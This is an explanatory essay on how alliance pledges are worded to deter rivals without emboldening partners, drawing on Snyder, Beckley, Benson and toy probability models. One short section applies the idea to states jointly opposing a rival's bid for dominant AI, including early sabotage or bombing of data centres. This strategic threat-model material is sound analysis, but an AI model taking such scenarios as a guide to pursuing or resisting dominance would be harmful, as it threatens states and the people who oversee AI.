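# Conditional and ambiguous security pledges as guards against entrapment

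## Entrapment, abandonment and the parts of a security pledge

A security pledge is a promise by one state to help another in a conflict, whether made in a treaty, a speech or a private note. Governments often give such pledges to discourage a third state from attacking. But a state that expects help may take risks it would otherwise avoid, which can draw the state that made the pledge into a war it did not want. Drafters try to deter attacks without encouraging such risks by limiting the events that bring a pledge into force, leaving the choice of response open, or not saying whether the state would fight at all.

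The United States faced this problem in 1954. Mao Zedong, chairman of the People's Republic of China, declared that Taiwan should be "liberated", and Communist forces began shelling Quemoy, a small island a few miles off the Chinese coast. Chiang Kai-shek's Nationalists, who had withdrawn to Taiwan after losing the Chinese civil war, still held Quemoy. President Dwight Eisenhower wanted to deter an invasion of Taiwan. But as the political scientist Brett Benson recounts in *Constructing International Security*, members of the administration also worried that Chiang might use a firm American promise to defend the offshore islands to pull the United States into a war on the mainland. Raids and shelling were constant around these islands, and an outsider would have struggled to tell who had started any particular fight.

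In the treaty the two governments signed that year, the United States agreed to defend Taiwan and the nearby Pescadores. The pledge otherwise covered only "such other territories as may be determined by mutual agreement", so neither Mao nor Chiang could be sure whether the United States would defend Quemoy. John Foster Dulles, the secretary of state, described the strategy as "deterrence by uncertainty". He also said the terms would not "enable the Chinese Nationalists to involve us in a war with Communist China".

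The United States was the guarantor in this story, the state that gives the pledge. Chiang's government was the partner, the state under protection, and the People's Republic was the rival, the state that the pledge should deter. (Scholars also write of defenders or patrons, protégés and adversaries.)

### The alliance security dilemma

Most later work on the guarantor's predicament starts from Glenn Snyder's *The Security Dilemma in Alliance Politics* (1984). In the original security dilemma, enemies each arm for their own safety and both end up less safe. Snyder applied the idea to allies, who have two competing fears. The partner fears abandonment, in which the guarantor does not come when needed. The guarantor fears entrapment, in which a partner's risky or aggressive conduct draws it into a conflict it did not want. Snyder credits both concepts to Michael Mandelbaum's 1981 book *The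 Nuclear Revolution*.

If the guarantor makes its pledge firmer, the partner worries less about abandonment and can more safely refuse a compromise or press a claim, which raises the guarantor's risk of fighting over aims it does not share. A looser pledge gives the partner a reason to be careful, but also a reason to doubt the alliance, and the partner may leave it. No degree of firmness removes both risks. Snyder thought the dilemma was harsher in a world of several great powers, such as Europe between 1904 and 1914, than in the two-bloc world of the Cold War.

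Snyder's later book, *Alliance politics*, develops the theory through twenty-two episodes of bargaining between allies from 1879 to 1914. *The Dilemma of Bilateral Asymmetric Alliances* (Ma, 2023) summarises what the book adds on the harms and causes of abandonment and entrapment. A state loses security if it is abandoned and autonomy if it is entrapped. An ally can entrap its protector by attacking without warning, by provoking the opponent into attacking, or by refusing to give way in a crisis until war breaks out. How likely the ally is to stand firm depends on how much it has at stake, how much risk it tolerates and how confident it is of support. The wording of a pledge can directly affect only its confidence of support, so an ally with a great deal at stake and a high tolerance for risk may gamble whatever the wording.

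Strong states are usually expected to fear entrapment, and weak ones abandonment. Peh, Park and Paik (2026), in *Navigating the Twin Risks in Alliance Security Dilemma*, accept this as a starting point but add that a weak ally can have both fears at once, and may feel each more sharply than its protector does, because it can neither prevent the stronger state's war nor easily stay out of it. In the late 1950s Japan feared that the American bases on its soil would drag it into a war with the Soviet Union or China. In the 1954 crisis, the United States feared that Chiang would draw it into a war over the disputed islands, while Australia, Canada and New Zealand feared that such a war might draw them in too, and pressed Washington to make him withdraw.

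Public opinion research offers some evidence about abandonment. In *Crafting Commitment*, Leppo surveyed South Korean citizens and found that an unreliable alliance partner lowered their trust in the agreement and made them want less military integration with that partner. The survey varied the partner's reliability, not the wording of its promise, so it bears only indirectly on drafting. It does suggest that a guarantor loses some support among its ally's public if it looks half-hearted.

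### Entanglement and entrapment

Writers often use "entrapment" for any unwanted war a state fights because of an ally. The political scientist Tongfi Kim proposed a narrower use, which Banka (2025) adopts in *Dangerous allies?*, a study of the United States and the Baltic states. Kim defines entanglement as a case in which an alliance compels a state to help its ally in a costly and unprofitable enterprise. Entrapment is the subset of these cases in which the ally has adopted "a risky or offensive policy not specified in the alliance agreement". Banka illustrates the difference with an example from Michael Beckley, another scholar of alliances. If China attacked Taiwan even though Taiwan had made no move toward independence, and the United States defended Taiwan out of commitment, the United States would be entangled but not entrapped.

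A clause that excludes wars the partner provoked guards against entrapment but not against entanglement, because a partner attacked without provocation still meets the condition. A guarantor that would not want to fight even then needs a looser promise, or no promise. If entrapment means conduct outside the agreement, as in Kim's definition, a vague agreement leaves the two governments free to argue afterwards over whether any entrapment took place.

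Whether the recent US war with Iran counts as entrapment depends on the definition. When the United States went to war alongside Israel, Secretary of State Marco Rubio told the press that Washington had known an Israeli action was coming and that it "would precipitate an attack against American forces". A commentary in War on the Rocks, an online magazine on security affairs, called this entrapment, on the ground that the United States was responding to an ally's decision to strike and not to an attack on its homeland. Kim's test is stricter, requiring evidence that the relationship compelled Washington to fight a war it did not otherwise want. The United States and Israel have no mutual defence treaty whose terms could settle what Israel might do, and Rubio's remark is good evidence about the timing of the US decision but weaker evidence about the motive.

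### Moral hazard and dual deterrence

Many of these worries stem from moral hazard, a partner's tendency to take more risks because the guarantor shares the consequences. The term comes from insurance, and Banka quotes Benson and colleagues comparing a state under an alliance treaty to an insured motorist who drives with less care. This can happen without any scheme by the partner, which may only bargain a little harder than it would have alone. The comparison fails in one respect, because courts can make an insurer pay but can't make a state go to war.

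A guarantor has to be believed, but extended deterrence, the threat of force on another state's behalf, is harder to believe than a threat to defend one's own territory. Benson describes how this problem came to dominate the field. Scholars asked how a state could bind itself, and their usual advice was to make a clear public commitment with no way out. Thomas Schelling, one of the founders of modern deterrence theory, criticized the American treatment of Quemoy because a loophole that the rival can see weakens the threat. Benson replies that Schelling left out moral hazard. Once the partner's reaction is considered, a loophole may be worth having if the remaining threat is still enough to deter the rival.

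Robert Jervis, a political scientist, used the term dual deterrence for using one pledge to discourage a rival from attacking and a partner from provoking an attack. These aims conflict because a guarantor deters the rival by threatening to use force and restrains the partner by threatening to withhold it. A weak and ambiguous commitment therefore gives the guarantor more bargaining power over its ally, while a firm, explicit one gives it more leverage over the adversary, as Snyder wrote in 1984.

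A guarantor can try to escape this dilemma by telling its ally and its opponent different things, as Eisenhower did. In Benson's account, the United States exchanged secret notes with the Nationalists which made clear that Washington would use its own discretion about helping them, while in public Eisenhower and Dulles talked freely about using nuclear weapons against Communist China. Snyder was wary of this approach because the guarantor has to restrain its ally without alienating it and deter its opponent without provoking it, using messages that are deliberately vague and may leak from one party to the other. He judged that a mixed approach can turn out better or worse than either plain support or plain restraint.

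The standard cautionary example of ambiguity is Britain's policy in July 1914. Sir Edward Grey, the British foreign secretary, would neither promise Germany British neutrality nor give France and Russia a firm guarantee. Many historians think both camps misjudged Britain as a result. Historians still dispute whether a plain statement would have prevented the war. Snyder cites Luigi Albertini, who thought it could have, and A. J. P. Taylor, who disagreed.

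### What a drafter can vary

Benson reduces a pledge to two elements, a condition and the obligation that follows if it is met. These are enough for classifying treaties, but a drafter must also decide who judges whether the condition has been met and how much to leave out of the text. The 1954 arrangement illustrates a choice on each of these four parts.

The trigger is the event that brings the pledge into force. Treaty lawyers call it the *casus foederis*, Latin for "the case of the alliance". Drafters can narrow it by place, kind of attack, the attacker's identity or who struck first. In 1954 the American drafters narrowed it by place. By contrast, Benson classes the Soviet Union's 1948 alliance with Romania as unconditional. It was meant to deter German aggression, but the text did not restrict Soviet intervention to any specific action.

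The response is what the guarantor owes once the trigger occurs. It can range from immediate war with all available forces to consultation or a shipment of arms. In the 1954 treaty, each side promised to act against the common danger in accordance with its constitutional processes, without specifying the action. A cautious guarantor might prefer to limit its help, for example to a fixed number of aircraft. Benson doubts that this works, because a strong state has every reason to win a war once it has entered, so neither the partner nor the rival will believe the limit.

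The drafter also chooses who decides whether the trigger has been met. This can be the partner, the guarantor, each member of an alliance separately or a joint council. An exclusion for provoked attacks gives the guarantor little protection if the partner decides whether an attack was provoked. The secret notes of 1954 kept the decision in Washington.

The last part of a pledge is what its text leaves unsaid. Some gaps are unintended, because nobody can foresee every incident. Others are deliberate, as with the status of Quemoy. A government can also share terms with its ally and hide them from its adversary. The Nationalists had read the notes, which Washington tried to keep from Mao.

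Three common forms of guarded pledge each loosen a different part. A conditional pledge loosens the trigger by applying only if stated conditions hold, for example that the partner did not provoke the attack. When they hold, it can be as binding as any other promise. A discretionary pledge loosens the response. The guarantor must do something but may choose what, as under Article 5 of the North Atlantic Treaty, NATO's founding agreement. An ambiguous pledge is a stance in which the guarantor deliberately does not say whether it would fight. Current American policy toward Taiwan is the best-known example. Formal models represent this as a probabilistic pledge, with a likelihood of intervention between 0 and 1. The guarantor can keep the power to decide under any of the three, and this often determines how loose the pledge is in practice.

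A conditional pledge is attractive because the partner can remove most of its doubt about being defended by behaving well. But the guarantor must be able to tell who started the fighting, and around Quemoy the United States could not be sure of that. An ambiguous pledge does not depend on assigning blame, but it leaves a well-behaved partner as uncertain as a reckless one. It may also fail to restrain anyone. Defense Priorities, a Washington think tank that argues for fewer American commitments, warns that "quasi-allies" with no formal guarantee may wrongly believe they have American protection and provoke their adversaries as a result.

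Most alliance pledges are conditional or ambiguous. Of 259 alliances formed between 1816 and 2000 to deter threats to their members, Benson counts 74, fewer than three in ten, that promised defence no matter what. Another 139 applied only if a state outside the alliance began the conflict, and 46 were "ambiguous", meaning that the members had no automatic duty to fight. That last category combines discretionary and ambiguous pledges, so the count cannot show how common each is. Priebe, Rooney and colleagues (2021) report in *Do Alliances and Partnerships Entangle the United States in Conflict?* that Washington has also used conditions, attaching them to limit the danger when it allied with states it thought likely to entrap it.

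### The same problem in a coalition against an AI bid

An AI bid is an attempt by a state or firm to build artificial intelligence strong enough to give it lasting dominance over others. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) argues that a state racing for such a "strategic monopoly" would threaten other states' survival whether it kept control of the system or lost it, and that they would disable the project before it could be used against them. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) also reasons that states would see a competitor's project as grounds for military intervention, and concludes that mutual restraint is the better course. If several threatened states promise to stand by one another, the promise may discourage the bid, but it may also encourage the most hawkish of them to sabotage or bomb a data centre early, expecting the others to face the retaliation with it. The hawkish state is then the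 partner, the other members are its guarantors, and whoever is making the bid is the rival. Such a pledge is in one respect harder to draft than Dulles's was, because it is meant to deter construction, which is not an attack. If it takes effect only after the rival strikes, it may come too late, but if it takes effect sooner, it may license the early strike that the other members fear.

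## Judging whether entrapment is a real risk

Any condition or ambiguity in a pledge gives the rival some reason to doubt it. If the partner was never likely to start a war, the guarantor has given up some deterrence without gaining any protection. So before choosing the wording, the guarantor needs to estimate how often partners drag their protectors into wars and which partners are likely to try.

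### Beckley's count of American conflicts

Michael Beckley examined the record of the United States, which has promised more protection than any other state. Since the Second World War it has signed defence pacts with more than 60 countries, which in 2015 held a quarter of the world's people and produced nearly three-quarters of the world's economic output. If alliances regularly pull states into unwanted wars, American history since 1945 should contain many examples.

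Beckley (2015), in *The Myth of Entangling Alliances*, examined how far formal alliance commitments drove American involvement in every US military conflict since 1948, the year he gives for the country's first peacetime alliance. Over 65 years he found five possible cases of entanglement: the Taiwan Strait crises of 1954 and 1995–96, the Vietnam War, and the interventions in Bosnia and Kosovo. He doubted even these, because in some Washington had other strong reasons to act or carefully limited its support, and in some its allies held it back.

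Beckley also found at least four conflicts in which allies kept the United States from escalating, and another seven in which Washington broke a commitment or stopped an ally from attacking someone else. In many of the wars America fought alongside allies, American officials were the main advocates of fighting and had to talk allies into joining. He blames most US overreach on what the scholar Richard Betts calls "self-entrapment", the habit of defining national interests too broadly and underestimating what a war will cost.

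Because Beckley studied only conflicts, he could not count the crises that an alliance prevented from starting. This bias, which he acknowledges, probably makes alliances look more dangerous than they are. A more awkward problem is that a count gives every case the same weight. *Entangling and Enabling Alliances*, in The American Conservative, quotes the commentator Daniel Drezner's remark that a finding that holds "except for Vietnam" has a pretty big exception. Drezner still accepted Beckley's broader conclusion that alliances are not the main reason the United States overcommits itself. But a guarantor has to consider the size of the loss as well as its frequency, and a single war on the scale of Vietnam in 65 years may be enough to justify guarding against entrapment.

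The list of cases also depends on what the researcher is looking for. Priebe and colleagues reviewed the research for RAND, an American policy institute, and concluded that entanglement had contributed to the wars in Korea, Vietnam and Libya and to two crises in the Taiwan Strait. Beckley's list has Bosnia and Kosovo in place of Korea and Libya. Beckley was looking for cases in which formal commitments drew the United States in. The RAND team also considered partners without a treaty, and counted cases in which the United States fought partly to protect its reputation or had come to treat an ally's interests as its own.

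The RAND team reached a firmer conclusion about entrapment in the narrow sense. It found that scholars had not identified any war in which the United States fought for an ally that an American commitment had emboldened to take risks. The review appeared in 2021, before the war with Iran.

### Why entrapment may be rare

Tongfi Kim, whose narrow definition of entrapment appeared earlier, explains why the list is short. As Peh and colleagues summarise the argument, strong states can prevent entrapment when they negotiate the terms, and can refuse it later because nobody can force them to fight. An ally that takes a risk outside the agreement also gives its protector an excuse not to fight. In Kim's view, strong states worry about entrapment more than abandonment mainly because they have little reason to fear abandonment.

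In *The Supply Side of Security*, Kim treats alliances as contracts in a market, where a state's bargaining power depends partly on how many countries can supply security. A guarantor with few competitors can insist on terms that suit it, but a weaker guarantor, or one that badly needs its partner's bases or territory, is less able to. Kim's reassurance therefore applies best to a superpower, and all of Beckley's evidence comes from one.

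Beckley's explanation overlaps with Kim's. He credits American leaders with putting loopholes into agreements, evading burdensome commitments, and keeping so many allies that their demands offset one another. He adds that explicit commitments sometimes restrained allies as well as adversaries.

But if loopholes help explain the low count, the count can't show that loopholes are unnecessary. There is also independent evidence that governments loosen their pledges when they expect trouble. Lai and Day, in *Reducing the Effects of Moral Hazard*, studied all alliances from 1816 to 1992. They expected moral hazard to be a bigger concern when members differed greatly in power, and found that such alliances tended to have weaker commitments. Members facing a greater threat made broader commitments. Chiba, Johnson and Leeds, in *Careful Commitments*, argue that democratic leaders face serious consequences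 for breaking a promise and so may prefer flexible or limited promises that they expect to keep.

This reply doesn't prove that the guards worked, either. American power may explain some of Beckley's seven cases of restraint or broken commitments better than the text of any treaty does. To separate the two, a researcher has to compare partners with guarded pledges to partners with unguarded ones, and a list of American wars doesn't allow that comparison.

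### How a pledge can change what the guarantor wants

Both Beckley and Kim compare what an ally wanted with what its protector wanted, and look for wars in which the protector gave way. David Edelstein and Joshua Shifrinson, two scholars of American strategy, argued in 2018 that this comparison starts too late, because a pledge can reshape the protector's interests long before any crisis. The protector's officials build bases, write war plans and give speeches about the ally's importance, and after some years they may sincerely believe that the ally's quarrels are their own. They may then join the ally's war without being pressured.

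In her review *Do Alliances Entangle* (2016), Jennifer Lind, a political scientist at Dartmouth College, called Beckley's article excellent but criticised its argument. According to McCallion's *Grand strategy* (2024), she objects that Beckley's definition excludes meaningful entanglement, although leaders often cite alliances to justify a war. McCallion defines entanglement as treating an ally's security as an end in itself instead of a means to one's own. By this definition, a war that Beckley attributes to shared interests may be entanglement if the alliance created those interests.

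The objection is hard to test because almost any war fought beside an ally can count as evidence of entanglement. A historian could partly test it by comparing how much officials valued a territory before and after the pledge. But a common enemy may have both prompted the pledge and changed how much they valued the territory.

If Edelstein and Shifrinson are right, however, the usual guards are incomplete, because a clause that lets the guarantor choose its response helps only if the guarantor still wants to stay out when it has to choose. A drafter who worries about this would need to do more than word the pledge carefully, for instance by regularly reviewing whether the partner still matters for the original reason.

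### Whether pledges deter rivals

The statistical studies cover many more states than Beckley did. Most analyse militarised interstate disputes, in which one state uses, displays or threatens force against another. For each pair of states in each year, researchers treat each state in turn as the possible attacker and check whether it started a dispute.

In *Do Alliances Deter Aggression*, Leeds (2003) reasoned that potential attackers learn from an alliance how likely outsiders are to intervene, and that what they learn depends on what the allies promised. Using a dataset of treaty obligations from 1815 to 1944, she found that states were less likely to start disputes against a country whose allies had promised to defend it. Support for the attacker had the opposite effect. Earlier researchers often grouped all alliances together, which may be why they disagreed about whether alliances caused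 or prevented wars.

Leeds and Jesse Johnson later extended the analysis to defence agreements worldwide from 1816 to 2001. A Rice University press release, *Study shows that defensive military alliances enhance peace* (2011), reports their finding that countries with defence pacts were less likely to be attacked and no more likely to attack others. If the second result held for every kind of defence pact, there would be little need for guards against entrapment.

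Michael Kenwick, John Vasquez and Matthew Powers argued instead that defensive alliances provoke conflict. In *When Do Defensive Alliances Provoke Rather than Deter*, James Morrow reanalysed the data from both sides of the debate. He found suggestive evidence that alliances provoke only when the states involved have no recent history of conflict or alliances, and deter when they do. So a new pledge against a state that is not yet an enemy may provoke conflict regardless of what the partner does with it.

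### Whether pledges embolden partners

The value of a guard depends on the partner's behaviour, which Benson, Bentley and Ray (2013) tested most directly in *Ally provocateur*. They suspected that Johnson and Leeds had found no emboldening because those two had grouped guarded and unguarded pledges together. In Benson and colleagues' data, conditional pledges outnumber unconditional ones by about eight to one, so a combined figure mostly reflects the conditional ones.

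The study covered 188,326 observations from 1816 to 2000, each recording one state's conduct toward another in one year. It was limited to pairs of states that were neighbours, lay within 400 miles of each other by sea, or included a major power. Under an unconditional pledge, the partner could strike first and still claim help. The study excluded pledges to support an offensive threat; including them would have inflated the result.

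They also distinguished "revisionist" states, meaning those that had publicly said they wanted to change the other state's territory, government or policies. This distinction matters in the raw figures.

| Type of state | Held an unconditional pledge? | Observations | Started a dispute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revisionist | Yes | 159 | 109 (69%) |
| Revisionist | No | 3,067 | 1,505 (49%) |
| Not revisionist | Yes | 10,294 | 21 (0.2%) |
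| Not revisionist | No | 174,806 | 564 (0.3%) |

Unconditional pledges were associated with slightly fewer disputes among states satisfied with the status quo, but with many more among revisionist states. The emboldening effect on revisionists remained statistically significant in a logistic regression, a standard model for yes-or-no outcomes, that controlled for differences in democracy, distance, relative power, shared alliances and years of peace.

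The article's table of predicted probabilities understates how much the wording of a pledge matters. In the table, a revisionist starts a dispute 32.1 per cent of the time with no alliance, 32.2 per cent with a conditional pledge and 32.5 per cent with an unconditional one. The article calculates these figures by adding separate effects to a base rate, but effects in a logistic model cannot be added that way. The coefficients imply that an unconditional pledge nearly doubles a revisionist's odds of starting a dispute. From a base of 32 per cent, this would raise the probability to about 47 per cent, compared with about 35 per cent for a conditional pledge. That difference is much closer to the gap in the raw figures.

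Another reason for caution is that the key group has only 159 observations, many of which may come from the same few pairs of states over several years. The study compares the coefficients for conditional and unconditional pledges but does not test whether chance could explain the difference. Its measure of revisionism may also partly measure conflict. About half of the revisionist observations contain a dispute that the revisionist started, compared with fewer than one in 300 of the others, which suggests that coders mostly noticed a state's ambitions once it was already in a dispute.

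Conditional pledges did not make revisionist states any more peaceful than having no pledge. The condition seems to have removed most of the encouragement without adding much restraint. But among non-revisionist states, conditional pledges were associated with fewer disputes.

Benson and colleagues also tested whether the two kinds of pledge deterred disputes. In their simplest model, targets with a conditional pledge faced slightly fewer disputes, while an unconditional pledge had no clear effect. In the full model, neither kind had a clear effect. These results don't establish that guards leave deterrence intact because, as they point out, a guarantor may accept the risk of an unconditional pledge when the threat to its partner is imminent. Partners in that much danger would face more attacks under any wording.

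A dispute is also not the same as entrapment. Many disputes never go beyond a threat, and the test does not show whether the guarantor ended up fighting. Amy Yuen, whose 2009 model Benson and colleagues discuss, argued that a partner with a protector may demand more in negotiations with little or no effect on the chance of war. Boldness may also help deter attacks. In *Inducing Deterrence through Moral Hazard in Alliance Contracts*, Benson, Adam Meirowitz and Kristopher Ramsay argue that an aggressor may leave a state alone because an ally's help has made it more willing to fight back. A guarantor should therefore worry more about a partner that uses its protection to start a conflict than about one that has only become more stubborn.

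### Whether guarantors can restrain their partners

A guarantor can also try to hold its partner back during a crisis. Songying Fang, Johnson and Leeds argued in 2014 that allies can restrain a state even when it is the one under threat. A state facing a demand may concede more if its ally wants a settlement and it needs that ally's support. An alliance can then prevent a war by making the target more willing to concede, as well as by deterring the attacker.

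More recently, Hwang (2025), in *The restraint effect of alliances on military responses during crises*, tested whether some allies are better at restraining their partners than others. Using regression models of states' military responses to crises, Hwang found additional restraint when a defence pact included a major power. The effect was clearest during the Cold War, so a guarantor today may not have as much influence over its partners as Washington or Moscow had then. Priebe and colleagues found that the United States had used military and economic aid to hold partners back, with both successes and failures.

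In some alliances, the weaker state restrains the stronger one. Peh and colleagues (2026) studied South Korea in three crises between the United States and North Korea, in 1993–94, 2002–05 and 2017–18. They describe how Seoul consulted Washington, sought support from other countries and offered North Korea inducements to negotiate, while trying to keep American protection. A guarantor that assumed its weaker partner was the reckless one would have misjudged all three crises.

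### What a guarantor can check

The strongest warning sign in these studies is a partner that wants to change the status quo. Benson and colleagues relied on public statements about territory, government and policy, which any foreign ministry can collect. Statements can mislead, since a government may keep up an old territorial claim for domestic reasons without meaning to act on it, or say nothing while it prepares to act. Military spending and training are a useful second check, particularly if the partner is buying equipment that would help it seize territory but do little to defend its own. If a partner is content with the status quo, even an unconditional pledge seems to carry little danger, judging by the raw figures.

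The guarantor should then ask whether the partner could start a war alone, even one it could not win. In 1954 Chiang Kai-shek had no realistic prospect of retaking mainland China with his own forces, but a raid from Quemoy could have set off a wider fight. A partner that needs the guarantor's fuel, intelligence or permission before it can attack is easier to stop. The guarantor should also find out how long the partner could fight without new supplies, because a threat to withhold aid will come too late if the partner can provoke the rival within hours.

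The partner's expectation of rescue is harder to observe, and it depends on more than the treaty. Benson and colleagues describe two reasons a state might join a war it dislikes: to preserve the alliance, or to keep its ally from realigning with another state. A partner that knows its guarantor has either reason may expect help even in cases the treaty excludes. The guarantor can start by asking its own officials what they would do if the partner provoked a war and began to lose it. If they would intervene, the partner probably knows this too, and a clause excluding provoked attacks will do little to restrain it.

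## Choosing how firm the pledge should be

Once a guarantor has formed a view of its partner, it has to decide how certain its help should seem. If it worries about both the rival and the partner, it can look for a level of doubt about its help at which neither wants to risk a conflict.

### A toy model of an ambiguous pledge

A little arithmetic with made-up numbers illustrates when such a level exists. Suppose the guarantor will join any war between the partner and the rival with probability p, whoever started it, and that both of them know p. If the rival attacks, it gains G when the guarantor stays out and loses C when the guarantor fights. An attack therefore earns it (1 − p)G − pC on average. It has no reason to attack when this is zero or less, which means

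p ≥ G/(G + C).

If the partner provokes a war, it gains B when the guarantor backs it and loses L when it has to fight alone. Provocation earns it pB − (1 − p)L on average, so it has no reason to provoke when

p ≤ L/(B + L).

If G = 4, C = 6, B = 3 and L = 7, the rival won't attack when p is at least 0.4, and the partner won't provoke a war when p is at most 0.7, so any p from 0.4 to 0.7 deters both. At p = 0.9, the rival has even less reason to attack, but the partner gains 2 on average by provoking a war. At p = 0.2, the partner avoids provoking a war, but the rival gains 2 on average by attacking.

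The range exists only if G × B is no larger than C × L. Its lower limit rises when the rival has more to gain, and its upper limit falls when the partner has less to lose.

| Case | Lowest p that deters the rival | Highest p that restrains the partner | Values of p that do both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original numbers | 0.40 | 0.70 | 0.40 to 0.70 |
| Rival's gain G rises to 9 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.60 to 0.70 |
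| Partner's loss L falls to 4 | 0.40 | 0.57 | 0.40 to 0.57 |
| Both changes together | 0.60 | 0.57 | None |

For a single change to close the range, G would have to pass 14 or L fall below 2. But two moderate changes can close it together, as in the last row. For instance, a rival might come to value a disputed island more while the partner builds up enough missiles to survive longer alone. The guarantor then has to decide which failure it fears more, or find another kind of pledge.

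### Adding a condition

A conditional pledge, unlike an ambiguous one, distinguishes a partner that provoked a war from one that did nothing wrong. Suppose the guarantor always helps when it judges an attack unprovoked and never helps otherwise, but misjudges who was at fault in a share e of cases. A rival that attacks without provocation then faces the guarantor with probability 1 − e, and a partner that provokes a war gets help with probability e.

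With the original numbers, the rival is deterred when 1 − e is at least 0.4, and the partner is restrained when e is at most 0.7. Both conditions hold when e is at most 0.6. Even a guarantor that assigned blame by tossing a coin would meet this standard, with an e of 0.5. Its pledge would be no different from an ambiguous one with p = 0.5.

If the guarantor judges better than chance, a conditional pledge can work in cases where an ambiguous one can't. In the last row of the table, no value of p works, but a conditional pledge does if e is at most 0.4. With the original numbers and e at 0.1, the conditional pledge would deter the rival until G passed 54 and restrain the partner until L fell below about a third.

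The economist Roger Myerson makes the general argument for conditions over vagueness in *Problems of Credible Strategic Conditionality in Deterrence* (2018). He holds that a threat's deterrent value is proportional to the probability of carrying it out after a provocation minus the probability of carrying it out without one. Unpredictability can only shrink that difference. Myerson writes about adversaries, but the same calculation applies to partners. A conditional pledge with an e of 0.1 makes help 80 percentage points more likely for a partner that behaves than for one that provokes. Under an ambiguous pledge the difference is zero, and the partner holds back only because it fears fighting alone.

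A conditional pledge also gives the rival more reason to behave. If p is 0.6 regardless of who starts the war, a rival that the partner has goaded into fighting is as likely to face the guarantor as one that attacked out of greed. Myerson points out that an adversary that expects no restraint in return for backing down may reasonably prefer to fight at once. The toy model leaves out this effect on the rival, so it probably understates the case for conditions.

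However, e looks like a fixed property of the guarantor's intelligence services in the model, when both sides will try to change it. A partner can stage an incident so that its own provocation looks like self-defence, and a rival can bait the partner into firing first. Myerson adds that any finite list of conditions can leave gaps for others to exploit, and recommends stating general principles and relying on independent, sympathetic observers to interpret them. Outside observers would be harder for a partner to manipulate than an ally's embassy, but they may not reach a view before the guarantor has to decide whether to fight.

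The guarantor also has to be willing to refuse help. Suppose it judges blame correctly nine times in ten but would rescue a partner it judged guilty 70 per cent of the time, because it could not accept the partner's defeat. The partner's chance of help after a provocation is then 0.1 + (0.9 × 0.7), or 0.73, which is just enough to make provocation worthwhile.

A drafter can also combine a condition with some doubt. Suppose the partner has so little to lose that it will provoke a war whenever its chance of backing is above 0.2, and the guarantor has an e of 0.3. A purely ambiguous pledge fails because deterring the rival still takes a chance of at least 0.4, which is enough to make the partner provoke a war. A firm conditional pledge also fails, because it gives a guilty partner a 0.3 chance of help. But if the guarantor promises a 60 per cent chance of help after an attack it judges unprovoked,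 and none otherwise, both hold back, because the rival faces a 0.42 chance of intervention and a guilty partner has only a 0.18 chance of help.

### Whether a government can promise a probability

A government decides whether to fight by looking at its interests when a war breaks out, so it is not obvious how it could commit itself to a 55 per cent chance of fighting. According to Reiter (2025), in *Introduction*, Schelling's remedy for doubt about a firm promise was for states to tie their hands by making it impossible or far too damaging to go back on their word. Nobody has an equally simple device for making a partial commitment.

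The political scientist James Fearon raised a related objection in 1997. In his model, a guarantor shows that it is serious by taking on a burden or risk, such as moving troops or staking its reputation. If it takes on less than a serious guarantor would, the rival concludes that it won't fight. The model therefore predicts that governments won't make half-hearted commitments, and Fearon was puzzled that they so often do. Benson replies, as he did to Schelling, that the model leaves out the partner. If the rival knows that a weak signal may be meant to restrain the partner, it can't take the signal as proof that the guarantor won't fight.

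Benson doesn't base his own theory on feigned weakness, however, because researchers can rarely distinguish it from real indecision. Domestic politics can also produce a weak signal. In the late 1940s, the Truman administration gave the Chinese Nationalists meager financial support because it wanted to abandon a losing side but had to appease the Nationalists' American supporters. A historian who read this as a deliberate attempt to restrain Chiang would be mistaken.

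Benson instead defines ambiguity as a single public promise, made in advance, that the guarantor will intervene with some probability. To make the promise credible, the guarantor hands the decision to something outside its control. In his deliberately silly example, a state that wants a 25 per cent chance of intervening could make intervention depend on the relative heights of randomly chosen world leaders. In practice, many alliances leave the decision to an external body whose choice nobody knows when the treaty is signed.

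This makes a probabilistic pledge coherent, but a committee or legislature is a poor substitute for a lottery because both the partner and the rival can lobby it, and its members will have views about who deserves help. In practice p, the probability that the guarantor will help, is mostly an estimate that others form from the guarantor's laws, forces and past conduct. A drafter can raise or lower that estimate but is unlikely to fix it within a few percentage points.

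### Benson's theory of commitment design

The toy model starts with a partner and a rival that either fight or don't. Real disputes usually begin with demands, and a pledge can change what each side demands even if no war follows. Benson (2012), in *A Theory of Commitment Design*, builds this into a game with four steps:

1. The guarantor chooses a type of pledge.
2. The partner and the rival bargain over something they both want.
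3. If they fail to agree, they go to war.
4. The guarantor chooses how much help to send.

The partner and the rival anticipate the last step when they bargain, and the guarantor anticipates their bargaining when it chooses the pledge. Neither the partner nor the rival expects the guarantor to send only a little help if it joins the war.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the partner and the rival each hold half of a disputed territory. The partner would win a war 30 per cent of the time alone and 80 per cent of the time with help. The winner would take everything, and each side would lose the equivalent of a tenth of the territory's value by fighting. With no pledge, war is worth 0.6 of the territory to the rival, more than the half it already holds, so it demands more land. With a firm pledge, war is worth 0.7 to the partner, so the partner demands more land. If the chance of help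 is between 0.2 and 0.6, neither side expects to do better by fighting than by keeping its half.

Benson argues that ambiguity tends to produce settlements closer to what the guarantor wants, because two sides that are unsure about outside help have reason to make moderate demands. Under a firm pledge, the rival might give in to the partner's demands, so the guarantor's promise could move the border without a war to alert anyone to the moral hazard.

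Benson works through three versions of the game. In the simplest, only the rival can start the dispute, and the guarantor sees everything that leads to war. In the second, either side can start it, which gives a conditional pledge its purpose. In the third, the guarantor can't see some of the two sides' actions.

The hidden actions matter because a condition is only as good as the guarantor's ability to check it. Benson (2012) predicts in *Testing the Implications for Alliance Design* that a guarantor that can't observe how a war began will choose an ambiguous or unconditional pledge more often than a conditional one. Which of the two it should prefer depends on its aims. A guarantor that shares its partner's view of the dispute loses little if the partner bargains hard, so it can make a firm pledge. If it wants a different settlement, it has more reason to leave its help in doubt. A guarantor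 that cares a great deal about the partner's survival may also accept a firm pledge in order to deter the rival. Benson (2013) clarifies in *Errata* that a guarantor that would make no pledge even if it could see everything shouldn't make one when it can't.

Benson expects the strongest guarantors to be the most cautious, because their help changes a partner's prospects the most. In the example of the divided territory, suppose the guarantor's help made victory certain instead of 80 per cent likely. Both sides would then be content if the chance of help were between about 0.14 and 0.43. A stronger guarantor can deter with a looser promise, and also needs one to restrain its partner.

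Benson therefore predicts that powerful guarantors will give weak partners ambiguous pledges, and that stronger partners will get conditional ones. In the toy model, one possible reason is that a weak partner would suffer badly if it had to fight alone, so L is large and doubt is enough to restrain it. A stronger partner fears abandonment less, which lowers the ceiling on p and may leave no workable range, in which case the guarantor needs to attach a condition.

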